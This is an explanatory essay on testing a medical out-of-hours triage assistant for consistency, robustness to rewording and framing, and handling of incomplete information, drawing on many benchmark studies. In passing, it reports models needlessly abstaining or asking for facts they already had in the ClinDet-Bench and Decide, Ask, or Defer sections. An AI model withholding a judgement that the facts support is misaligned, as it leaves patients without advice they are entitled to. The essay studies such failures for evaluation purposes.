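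Testers can deal with much of this when they write the expected behaviour. If a panel of doctors is divided between same-day care and a routine appointment for a message, testers can accept both and still fail a reply that recommends self-care. Pass^k then measures whether the assistant stays within the acceptable range, while pairwise disagreement measures how much its advice varies within that range. Testers can also require the assistant to say that the decision is a close one. An assistant that does so in every run is consistent about the uncertainty, which seems more useful to a patient than a firm recommendation that changes between runs.

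Disagreement among doctors doesn't justify all variation, however. Some of it may come from facts missing from the vignette, and Landon and colleagues think a fuller clinical picture might have made their models more consistent. In 17 of the 107 cases in the cancer study, all four models' first replies differed from the team's decision. This was more likely when the specialists had little confidence in their decision, but their confidence was low in only seven of the 107 cases. Jo and colleagues also found the models least accurate on surgery, the decision with the greatest consequences. Uncertainty among the experts is only one possible reason.

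### When a model is consistently wrong

The assistant in the small table always tells the patient with the swollen calf to stay at home. Its majority share is 100%, its pairwise disagreement is zero and its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. Only the measures that use the correct advice show that anything is wrong. Landon and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which recommended keeping the pneumonia patient in hospital in all five runs, a defensible choice, but consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in its reasoning.

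Consistent errors are easier to find and repair. A single run is enough to expose the wrong advice about the calf, provided the testers included that scenario. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, since its developers can correct those tasks or keep the agent away from them. But the developers can do this only once they know which tasks fail, and until then every patient who sends the message about the calf gets the wrong advice.

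Consistent errors are also harder for users to detect. Landon and colleagues suggest that doctors consider asking a model more than once, or asking several models. Differing answers would warn the doctor of a problem, but matching answers may make the doctor trust the advice more, even though five identical replies about the calf are no better than one. The explanations don't help much either, since Jo and colleagues found them fluent and clinically phrased whether or not the recommendation matched the team's.

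A common way to reduce variation is to have the software run the model several times and pass on the most frequent answer, but the same limit applies. If a model gives the right advice in 80% of runs, a vote over five independent runs will be right 94% of the time. The vote raises a 60% rate only to 68%, and it lowers a 40% rate to 32%. In the calf example, where no run gives the right advice, the rate stays at zero.

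In the cancer study, each model's most frequent reply agreed with the team two to seven percentage points more often than its average single reply did. But this comparison leaves out five to ten cases per model that had no most frequent reply. If those cases count as failures, the advantage shrinks to just over one point for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and becomes a small disadvantage for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

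## Testing variations in wording and framing

Pass^k and the other measures that count successes depend on knowing the right advice, so doctors have to label every message first. A health service with 3,000 stored messages may not be able to pay for that. It can still test the assistant on them by altering each message in a known way and checking how the advice changes.

### Relations that replace the right answer

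A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a system's output should respond to a particular change of input. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two towns on two-way roads. A tester may not know the shortest distance from Leeds to Dover, but it must equal the distance from Dover to Leeds, and closing a road can't reduce it. If the program breaks either rule, at least one of its two answers is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

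Both kinds of rule apply to the out-of-hours assistant. Using synonyms, making typing errors, reordering the facts or adding irrelevant details, such as what was on television, should not change its advice. Other changes should move the advice in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a red-flag symptom (a warning sign of serious illness) must not lower the urgency. Removing a fact fits neither rule, because the remaining facts may no longer be enough to determine the right advice.

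Let *u* be the urgency of the advice, from 0 for self-care to 3 for an ambulance. Three relations for the assistant are:

| Relation | Original message | Changed message | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors don't matter | "I'm 58. My chest has felt tight for 40 minutes and I'm sweating a lot." | "Im 58. My chest has felt tihgt for 40 mins and im sweating alot." | *u*(changed) = *u*(original) |
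| A new red flag must not lower urgency | "I've got a fever, my back hurts and it burns when I pee." | The same, plus "Now I can't stop shaking and I feel confused." | *u*(changed) ≥ *u*(original) |
| In an emergency, the patient's own harmless explanation must not lower urgency | "Worst headache of my life, came on in seconds while I was washing up." | The same, plus "I probably just need more sleep." | *u*(changed) ≥ *u*(original) |

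A script can check these relations on thousands of messages overnight, and doctors only need to read the pairs that break one. But an assistant that told everyone to stay at home would satisfy all three of them, so testers still need some scenarios with known answers.

The second relation is also lenient. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf adds that she is now short of breath, which could mean that a clot has reached her lungs. If the assistant recommends self-care both times, the relation holds because the urgency has not fallen. A stricter version would require the urgency to rise unless it is already at the maximum. A doctor would have to confirm that the new symptom is serious enough to change the advice.

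In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, three orthopaedic surgeons, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), applied the stricter kind of relation to ChatGPT. They wrote 20 pairs of vignettes that differed in one clinical fact, such as fever, a history of cancer or muscle weakness, and specified in advance which way the advice should change. The advice did not change as specified in six pairs (30%), most often because the urgency stayed the same after they added a red flag. A relation that only requires urgency not to fall would not have detected the failures where it stayed the same.

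### Separating rewording from chance

Gökmen and colleagues ran each vignette only once with each prompt, so some of the six failures may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

Suppose the assistant advises an ambulance in 90% of runs on the original chest message and same-day care in the rest. On the misspelled copy, it advises an ambulance in 60% of runs. A tester who sends each message once will see different advice 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). But two runs of the original already differ 18% of the time, and two runs of the copy 48%, an average of 33%. Only the remaining nine percentage points come from the rewording. For any two rates *p* and *q*, this excess is the square of their difference:

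[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

If the rewording has no effect, the excess is zero, however variable the assistant is.

Testers have to estimate the two rates from a limited number of runs. Ten runs of each message might produce nine ambulance recommendations for the original and six for the copy. Testers can judge that gap by shuffling the 20 replies at random between the two messages many times. A gap of three or more, in either direction, appears in 30% of shuffles, so this result is weak evidence that the two rates differ. With 40 runs of each message and the same proportions (36 and 24), a gap of 12 or more appears in only about 0.4% of shuffles.

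Picking out the best and worst of several wordings is especially risky. If the assistant succeeds 80% of the time whatever the wording, and testers try five wordings ten times each, the best and worst success rates will differ by nearly 30 percentage points on average by chance.

Larger studies can separate the variation in results due to the case, the wording and the run. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance. The analysis in *Brittlebench* (2026) assumes that variation between runs is negligible when decoding is nearly deterministic, so its estimate of the variation due to wording is an upper limit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that such calculations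 require all the wordings to pose the same task, with the same content and answer format.

### What rewording does to medical answers

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, measured the effect of rewording against a baseline of repeated runs. They changed patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect treatment. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and put the text entirely in lower case or in capitals. The messages came from invented cancer cases and a medical forum on Reddit. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. A small language model then identified whether each reply recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

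All nine changes to the message altered the advice on managing at home more often than rerunning the original did. The increase ranged from 5.4 percentage points for capitals to 12.9 for colourful language, with a reported average of 7.3. For advice on visits and tests, the increase was smaller, at about three points. Many of the shifts in advice were towards less care, and the models wrongly switched to recommending home management about four points more often than in the baseline.

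The baseline was the disagreement between runs of the original message. This keeps ordinary variation out of the result, but it can hide a real effect. Suppose a model recommends home management in 50% of runs on the original message and 90% of runs on the reworded one. The advice will differ between an original run and a reworded run 50% of the time, as often as it differs between two original runs. Testers should therefore compare the rates of each kind of advice as well as counting changes.

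In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions. Seven of the changes reduced accuracy, by about seven points on average. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the models read a plain vignette and by 7.6 in a conversation of several turns, although Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem.

Small models that run on an ordinary computer are also sensitive to phrasing. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five of them on 600 medical questions, each in five styles: original, formal, simplified, role-play as a doctor, and the bare question. The temperature was 0, which should remove most run-to-run variation. Gemma 2 was the most consistent, yet it chose the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 licensing-exam questions.

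Role-play caused the largest drop in accuracy. Phi-3 Mini answered 48% of the exam questions correctly when given only the question but 26.5% when told to act as a doctor, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In the same study, Llama 3.2 had its best score on one dataset, 65%, with role-play, which contradicts Hariprasad's conclusion that role-play lowered accuracy for every model and dataset.

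Some of Phi-3's drop may be due to truncated replies rather than weaker medical knowledge. The software cut every reply off after ten tokens, so a model that began by introducing itself as a senior physician would have reached the limit before answering. About 105 of Phi-3's replies to the exam questions, or roughly one in ten, contained no valid answer, while the drop amounts to only 43 questions.

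*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides weaker evidence. The study tested older models such as GPT-3.5 on 100 exam questions per condition. Changes to sentence structure reduced the share of valid responses from 98–99% to 93–95%. The paper's conclusion presents these figures as accuracy, but by the study's definition a valid response need not be correct.

### The same case for three audiences

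Framing is the context of a question, such as who seems to be asking and why. Gökmen and colleagues paired each of 80 fictional shoulder and elbow vignettes with three fixed prompts, which told ChatGPT that it was answering a patient, supporting a general physician or supporting an orthopaedic surgeon. This gave 240 responses, all from GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026. Two surgeons scored the responses without being told which prompt had produced each one.

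The main outcome was under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient needs, in the 24 vignettes with red flags.

| Framing | Under-triage in red-flag vignettes | Mean score for all vignettes (0–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 of 24 (41.7%) | 5.67 |
| General physician | 6 of 24 (25.0%) | 6.48 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 7.12 |

The pattern is worrying because patients are the least able to spot a mistake, but the numbers are small. The difference between the patient and surgeon prompts was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), and the difference between the patient and physician prompts was not significant (*p* = 0.359).

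The prompts differed in more than their audience. The one for patients asked for "clear, patient-friendly language", while the one for surgeons asked which unsafe actions ChatGPT should "explicitly" tell them to avoid. Reassurance that might delay care counted as under-triage, even if the reply used urgent wording elsewhere, and a request for friendly language could easily produce such reassurance. To isolate the effect of the audience, testers would have to change only the sentence that names it and run each version several times.

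The difference matters to developers whatever its cause. The assistant's built-in instructions are also a framing, and patients never see them. The study suggests that a product for patients should be tested with its own instructions, because the same model may look much safer under a prompt written for specialists.

### Right every time

Most of these models are old by late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones, although not on medicine. The benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each model and used the results to estimate the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row.

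The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. For Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

Such a strict criterion inevitably lowers scores somewhat. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored only 70% (0.978¹⁶) if its failures had been spread evenly, but they were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating one wording would have exposed only some of these failures. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question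 at random from such a family would have a 75% chance of picking one that the model always answered correctly.

These figures don't carry over directly to a medical assistant. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions. Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the 16-answer measure. A variant could also have a different correct answer from the original, so the results show reliability on similar questions, not how often rewording alone changes an answer.

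The questions were also only relatively easy for people. Human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, fewer than the best models did. The raters were not asked to answer all the variants four times.

The models' reasoning effort also mattered. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 63.1% of families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, which is another reason to test with the product's own settings.

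### When two wordings carry the same information

The relation for typing errors assumes that the two messages describe the same clinical situation. For many rewordings, this is hard to establish. "Worst headache of my life" is colourful language, but it is also a warning sign that doctors learn to listen for. If testers tone it down to "I have a bad headache", they remove evidence, and milder advice may be reasonable. If they add the phrase to a message about an ordinary headache, they introduce a warning sign.

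Hesitation can be evidence too. A patient who writes "maybe a bit of chest tightness, I'm not sure" may have milder symptoms than one who is certain, or may simply be anxious about wasting a doctor's time. Spelling can also matter, since a patient whose fluent messages suddenly become garbled could be having a stroke.

Changing a patient's gender raises the same problem. The 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions specific to one sex, such as prostate cancer. But heart attacks at 58 are more common in men than in women, so swapping the gender in the chest message slightly changes the probability of a heart attack. The advice should still be to call an ambulance in both versions, because the risk is far above the level that justifies it. In a borderline case, a small difference in risk could justify different advice.

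Software that scores the similarity of two texts can't settle such questions. Alkaeed used it to select medical synonyms. One example correctly replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", but another replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body's sounds, with "stethoscope", the instrument. Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can also miss negation.

Human judges are better placed to decide whether two wordings ask for the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether paired prompts for a model grader, a language model that judges another system's outputs, called for the same evaluation. Their agreement was substantial (kappa 0.78). Clinicians would have to judge reworded patient messages, and a clinician who sees both versions side by side may miss an effect that one version would have had if read alone.

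In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians assessed original and reworded cases. Each version received about three opinions, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Five models answered the same questions about home management, visits and tests. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the majority recommendation from physicians was the same for both versions.

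| | Change in accuracy after rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' stability is partly a result of the selection, which removed every case where their majority verdict changed. The models' losses are more informative because they occurred on cases where rewording had not changed the physicians' verdict. But, as the paper acknowledges, an unchanged yes-or-no verdict doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. A physician might send both patients to a clinic while thinking one is much sicker.

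Rewording led to less care in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and often recommended even more after rewording. Testers therefore need to count errors of both too little and too much care.

Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or writing style changed. But when a language model summarised the case, the clinicians' decisions shifted and the models' did not. The summaries may have obscured or downplayed clinical details. If so, the clinicians were right to respond, and the models' stability was a weakness.

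Testers can use the clinicians' verdict to decide how closely the advice for two messages must match. If all the clinicians consider the messages equivalent, the advice should be the same. If they disagree, as they might about a hesitant tone, testers can allow the advice to differ by one level of urgency, but never to fall below the minimum that the clinicians would accept. For the man with the tight chest, that minimum is an ambulance, however casually he describes his symptoms.

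### Realistic wordings

A developer might object that many of these changes are artificial. Few patients write entirely in capitals or add random extra spaces between words. In the 2026 study, the instructions to make a message more colourful turned "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" into "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which hardly anybody would write. A model that performs poorly on such a sentence may still perform well with real patients.

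Even artificial changes to wording can expose a weakness. If two extra spaces change the advice from "seek care today" to "seek care now", the model was almost evenly split between the two answers, and some natural rewording will probably change its advice too. Faulty software can also add extra spaces. But such a test can't show how many patients would receive different advice.

To estimate how many real messages each feature affects, testers need to know how common it is. Suppose typing errors change the advice in 2% of the messages that contain them, and all capitals change it in 5%. If half of all messages contain typing errors and one in 200 is in capitals, typing errors change the advice in 100 of every 10,000 messages and capitals in between two and three. Typing errors therefore deserve far more attention, even though they have a smaller effect when they occur.

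The better remedy is to take the wordings from patients. Both studies by Gourabathina and colleagues used language models to generate the changes in tone. The 2025 paper named natural human rewordings as a next step, and the 2026 paper still listed their absence as a limitation.

Real messages from patients with chest pain make the effect of wording hard to isolate, because the patients also differ in age, symptoms and much else. A health service could get around this by showing 20 volunteers the same short film of a man describing chest tightness and sweating, and asking each to write the message the man might send. Some would leave out the sweating or add a detail, so a clinician would have to check which messages still contain the same facts. Those messages would be natural wordings of one case, and testers could run each of them repeatedly.

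## Ambiguous inputs and incomplete clinical information

Leaving the man's sweating out of a message changes the information in his case as well as the wording. Sometimes the remaining facts still justify clear advice, but in other cases the assistant should ask a question before it recommends anything.

### Four situations and their oracles

A message can be ambiguous, incomplete or self-contradictory. It can also be clear and complete but describe a case that doctors disagree about. The assistant should behave differently in each situation, so testers need a different oracle for each.

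| Situation | Example | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "I passed out on the sofa last night and my head hurts today." The patient may have fainted or just fallen asleep. | A set of acceptable answers. The reply may ask which it was, give advice for both readings, or recommend same-day care, which is safe for both. |
| Missing facts | "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" | A required question. The reply must ask about warning signs such as weakness on one side or trouble speaking. |
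| Contradiction | "I banged my head this morning. I don't take any medicines. Can I still have my warfarin tonight?" | A required flag. The reply must point out that warfarin is a medicine and makes bleeding after a head injury more likely. |
| Expert disagreement | A healthy woman of 30 gives a full account of a three-day sore throat with fever. Six of ten doctors recommend a routine appointment and four recommend self-care. | A spread of expert opinion. Either recommendation passes, but an ambulance fails. |

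Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) use a message about dizziness in *CARE-Bench*, a benchmark for medical triage. They note that the dizziness would be an emergency if the patient also had one-sided weakness, but might call only for self-care if the patient had skipped a meal and recovered quickly.

An ambiguous message may look much like an incomplete one, since a question can resolve both. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, separate ambiguity in the wording from ambiguity about the patient's circumstances. Software can sometimes fix unclear wording by rewriting the message, but rewriting can't recover a fact the patient never gave. They tested 1,034 cases with some symptoms withheld. Claude Opus 4.8 named the exact diagnosis in 1.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 4.5% when it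 rephrased the query first. When a separate program asked the patient a few targeted questions and passed on the answers, the figure rose to 70.1%. Requiring the exact diagnosis is a harsh criterion, though, and even without questions the model's top answer was in the right broad category of disease in 75.2% of cases.

A patient's message can also contradict the medical record. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes software that checks each statement against the record and labels it as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap in the record or clinically irrelevant. The software gives a two-year-old list of medicines less weight than an old allergy entry, because medicines usually change more often than allergies. The required flag should therefore mark the conflict without implying that the record is right.

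Some apparent contradictions in a patient's account are mistaken explanations. In a test case from *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models* (2025), a patient blames a month-long dry cough on a past virus, but also mentions getting tired on stairs, a long flight and a swollen leg, which together suggest a blood clot in the lungs. The reference answer lists this as a contradiction, although the reported facts are compatible with one another and conflict only with the patient's own diagnosis. For a triage assistant, the case is better treated as a framing variant, in which a harmless explanation must not lower the urgency.

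Whether testers detect expert disagreement on a case depends on how many experts they consult. If doctors would split 60 to 40 on a case, two randomly chosen doctors will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the case will look clear-cut. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 29,511 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion, most involving only a few doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of these judgements. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria on seeking more context, and was 25.8% for emergency referrals. Testers should therefore check that several doctors agree a question is required before they fail an assistant for not asking it.

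### How often models ask

Language models have tended to answer ambiguous requests without asking what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when asked for an answer, the models nearly always gave one, and even those that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

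The ten models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages. A medical assistant that searches a health service's guidance before replying may have the same problem, because a relevant leaflet could make a vague message look answerable. However, these models were old by 2026, and newer ones seem more likely to ask about symptoms.

A model can ask relevant questions and still give advice too early. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only afterwards mentions having diabetes and skipping insulin. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but nine gave home-care advice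 before the patient had answered. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 gave such advice.

The instruction didn't reliably produce the right question, though. With it, all 12 first replies asked at least three relevant questions, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines, compared with none without it. A test oracle that only counted questions would have passed all three models. One run per case and model is too few to estimate how often each model would ask.

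*CARE-Bench* reveals each patient's facts in up to three stages. After each stage, the right action is to ask for information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. Eleven models, given a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented, replied to 269 stages, and a model grader classified each reply as one of the four actions. When the right action was to ask for information, only 33.5% of the replies did so clearly enough to count.

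The words "action-oriented" may have discouraged questions, and the scoring is debatable because it required choosing one action per reply. ChatGPT's reply to the dizzy patient began with advice to sit or lie down, listed a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and ended with four sensible questions. Hua and her co-authors object that a dizzy person may never reach the questions, but another doctor might consider the warnings more important than brevity. GPT-5.5 drafted the reference labels, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked them where needed, so the labels carry less authority than those from a panel of experienced doctors would.

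Simply telling models to ask can make them ask too much. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. The reward for a question measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as calculated by a second model that stays fixed:

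reward = log *p*(correct answer | request and reply) − log *p*(correct answer | request)

A vague question receives almost no reward because the reply barely changes the probability. The other reward depends on whether the request was actually ambiguous. The trained model, with only about seven billion parameters, outperformed the strongest competing system, which used a larger model. The tests covered questions about tables, passages and general knowledge, not medicine.

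Better reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough for models to handle incomplete information well. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming tasks, models that reason at length before replying wrote better code when the requirements were complete but did not ask substantially better questions when the requirements were incomplete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem worsened as conversations went on.

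### When incomplete facts are enough

An incomplete case is determinable if the known facts already settle the answer. A model does not need to ask for the missing information in such a case. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical scores to test whether models can recognise when a case is determinable. A clinical score gives points for a patient's findings and compares the total with a threshold.

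To check whether a case is determinable, a tester calculates the lowest total the patient could have, *S*min, by giving every missing item its fewest points. Giving every missing item its most points produces the highest possible total, *S*max. If the threshold is *T*, there are three possibilities:

- If *S*min ≥ *T*, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing facts are.
- If *S*max < *T*, the patient cannot meet it.
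- If *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max, the missing facts could change the answer, so the case is undeterminable.

The CHADS₂ score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

Suppose a man of 65 with atrial fibrillation has had a stroke, and his notes don't mention heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes. A second man of 65 has notes that don't mention those three conditions or a stroke.

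| Item | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Age 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous stroke | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Heart failure | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| High blood pressure | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Diabetes | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Possible total | 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| High risk (2 or more)? | Yes | Undeterminable |

The first man is at high risk even if he has none of the other conditions. *ClinDet-Bench* gives his range as 3 to 5, which looks like an error carried over from a fuller version of the case that includes high blood pressure, but the verdict is the same. Asking the second man about strokes would be enough to determine his risk if he answered yes. If he answered no, his range would shrink to 0 to 3 and he would need further questions.

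### What ClinDet-Bench found

A physician wrote 94 cases based on 16 clinical scores. In 32 cases the information was complete, in 30 it was incomplete but still sufficient to determine the answer, and in 32 the answer could not be determined. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Each model first had to explain every score and then received only the cases for scores it had explained correctly. This screening ruled out ignorance of the scoring rules as the main cause of errors.

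They tried three prompts. One asked only for the verdict and another told the model to think step by step. The last added a warning that mistakes could send the user to prison, and that the model should choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. Combining the results for all eight models gives these totals:

| Prompt | Complete cases correct | Determinable cases correct | Undeterminable cases correct |
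|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 221 of 226 (98%) | 190 of 214 (89%) | 100 of 226 (44%) |
| Step by step | 224 of 226 (99%) | 193 of 214 (90%) | 124 of 226 (55%) |
| Step by step with warning | 223 of 226 (99%) | 185 of 214 (86%) | 144 of 226 (64%) |

Accuracy was nearly perfect on complete cases but fell sharply on undeterminable ones, a drop that a test with only complete cases would not have detected. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only three of its 28 undeterminable cases.

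The physician also classified the 125 errors that the models made when thinking step by step. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a value for a missing fact. For example, Gemini 3 Pro assessed a man with an inflamed pancreas using a score with eight items and a threshold of 3. Four items were normal and the other four, all blood tests, were missing, so the score could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Gemini wrote that at least three of the missing results would have to be abnormal to reach the threshold, then answered "Not met".

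Another 18 errors (14.4%) occurred because models treated missing information as decisive, usually by giving no judgment. For example, GPT-5.2 answered "Unable to determine" for a newborn with one item missing from the Apgar score, a check of a baby's condition at birth in which 7 or more is normal. The baby already had 7 points, and the missing item could only add more.

Watanabe and colleagues say that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention, that is, refusing to judge when the facts are sufficient. The table partly supports this trade-off. Adding the warning produced 20 more correct answers on undeterminable cases and eight fewer on determinable ones. But Gemini 3 Pro avoided the trade-off, getting all its determinable cases right with all three prompts while its accuracy on undeterminable cases rose from 43% to 67%. The models date from 2025 or earlier,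 and newer ones may do better on both kinds of case.

The benchmark requires certainty, which doctors rarely have. A doctor who saw the man with the inflamed pancreas might reasonably think that a severe case was unlikely, start treatment and order the missing blood tests. Gemini may have estimated the odds well, but it mistakenly presented a likely answer as settled. Watanabe and colleagues tested no doctors, reasoning that a task with fixed rules has a theoretical human score of 100%, though busy doctors might well score lower.

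Testers can apply the same rule to the out-of-hours assistant by replacing the score with urgency. Doctors imagine the most and least worrying facts that the message could plausibly have left out. The man with the tight chest needs an ambulance whether or not he is sweating, so if he doesn't mention it, asking would only delay the ambulance. For the dizzy patient, anything from self-care to an ambulance could be right, so the assistant should ask. The difficulty is that doctors have to agree on how remote a possibility to ignore, because almost any message could leave out signs of an emergency.

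### Deciding, asking and deferring

When the known facts don't settle a case, an assistant can ask for another fact or hand the case to a clinician. Many tests count both as abstention, although the two have very different consequences for the patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) treats them as separate actions.

In one study, three models were given 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts about each of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 evidence states. In each state, each model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

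| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

In 137 of the 200 states, at least two models chose different actions. Qwen requested more information in half the states where it already had every available fact. The study can't show which model chose best, because the dataset gives the correct diagnosis for each patient but not the correct action. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, so its results may not represent how it behaves in a product.

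Yang and Wu then tested whether the option to ask for more information made Qwen safer, by comparing its results with a version of the task in which it could only decide or abstain. In that version, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, and received one extra fact each time it did, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or referrals. However, Qwen no longer made 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. It also made new mistakes in other states, so wrong diagnoses only fell from 32 to 30.

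### Choosing which question to ask

Research on models' ability to ask for missing clinical information took shape with *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which turned exam cases into conversations. The model received only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a simulated patient could supply the rest. GPT-4 and the other models of the time never asked for more unless the instructions gave them that option. With the option, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the same few facts.

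The main difficulty was deciding when to stop asking questions. Li and her co-authors had the models rate their confidence and give reasons before each turn, then averaged several ratings. This improved accuracy by 22.3%, but accuracy was still 10.3% lower than when the models had all the facts at the start.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much diagnostic accuracy fell when different kinds of information were missing. The study hid one category of facts at a time from the model Llama 3.3-70B in 469 cases from exams, a medical journal and *MediQ*. Hiding laboratory results reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, imaging results by 16.6, symptoms by 7.2 and physical examination findings by 7.1.

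These drops are averages over cases that can still be diagnosed from the remaining information and cases that can't. Hiding the symptoms may change nothing if a scan already shows the disease, but may make a diagnosis impossible if the symptoms were the only clue. The masking experiments don't separate these two kinds of case. To find out whether a model should have asked for more information, a tester must have a doctor review each case after the information has been removed.

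MedClarify also chooses questions by how much uncertainty they are likely to remove. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of diagnosis *i*. Suppose four diagnoses are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. A question that splits them two and two leaves 1 bit whatever the answer, so it removes 1 bit. A question that singles out one diagnosis leaves nothing a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise. It removes only 0.81 bits on average. MedClarify refines this calculation by treating closely related diseases as partly the same.

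When all categories of information were hidden at the start, MedClarify was right 26.9 percentage points more often than the same model answering without asking questions. It was only 5.7 points better than a system that asked questions without calculating their value, so most of the gain came from asking questions at all. The simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no answers, which real patients often don't.

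In triage, the most informative question may not be the best one to ask first. Suppose a patient has four possible diagnoses, of which one is a heart attack and the other three are harmless. The assistant should first ask the question that singles out the heart attack, even if another question would remove more uncertainty. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the safety of the questions.

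An example from the MedClarify paper shows how a case can contain too little information for a diagnosis but enough to judge urgency. A 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. MedClarify asks ten questions and correctly identifies an inflamed pancreas, while the simpler system asks ten others and wrongly diagnoses a heart problem. MedClarify clearly does better on diagnosis. But the out-of-hours assistant should fail if it behaves like either system, because it should recommend an ambulance before asking any questions.

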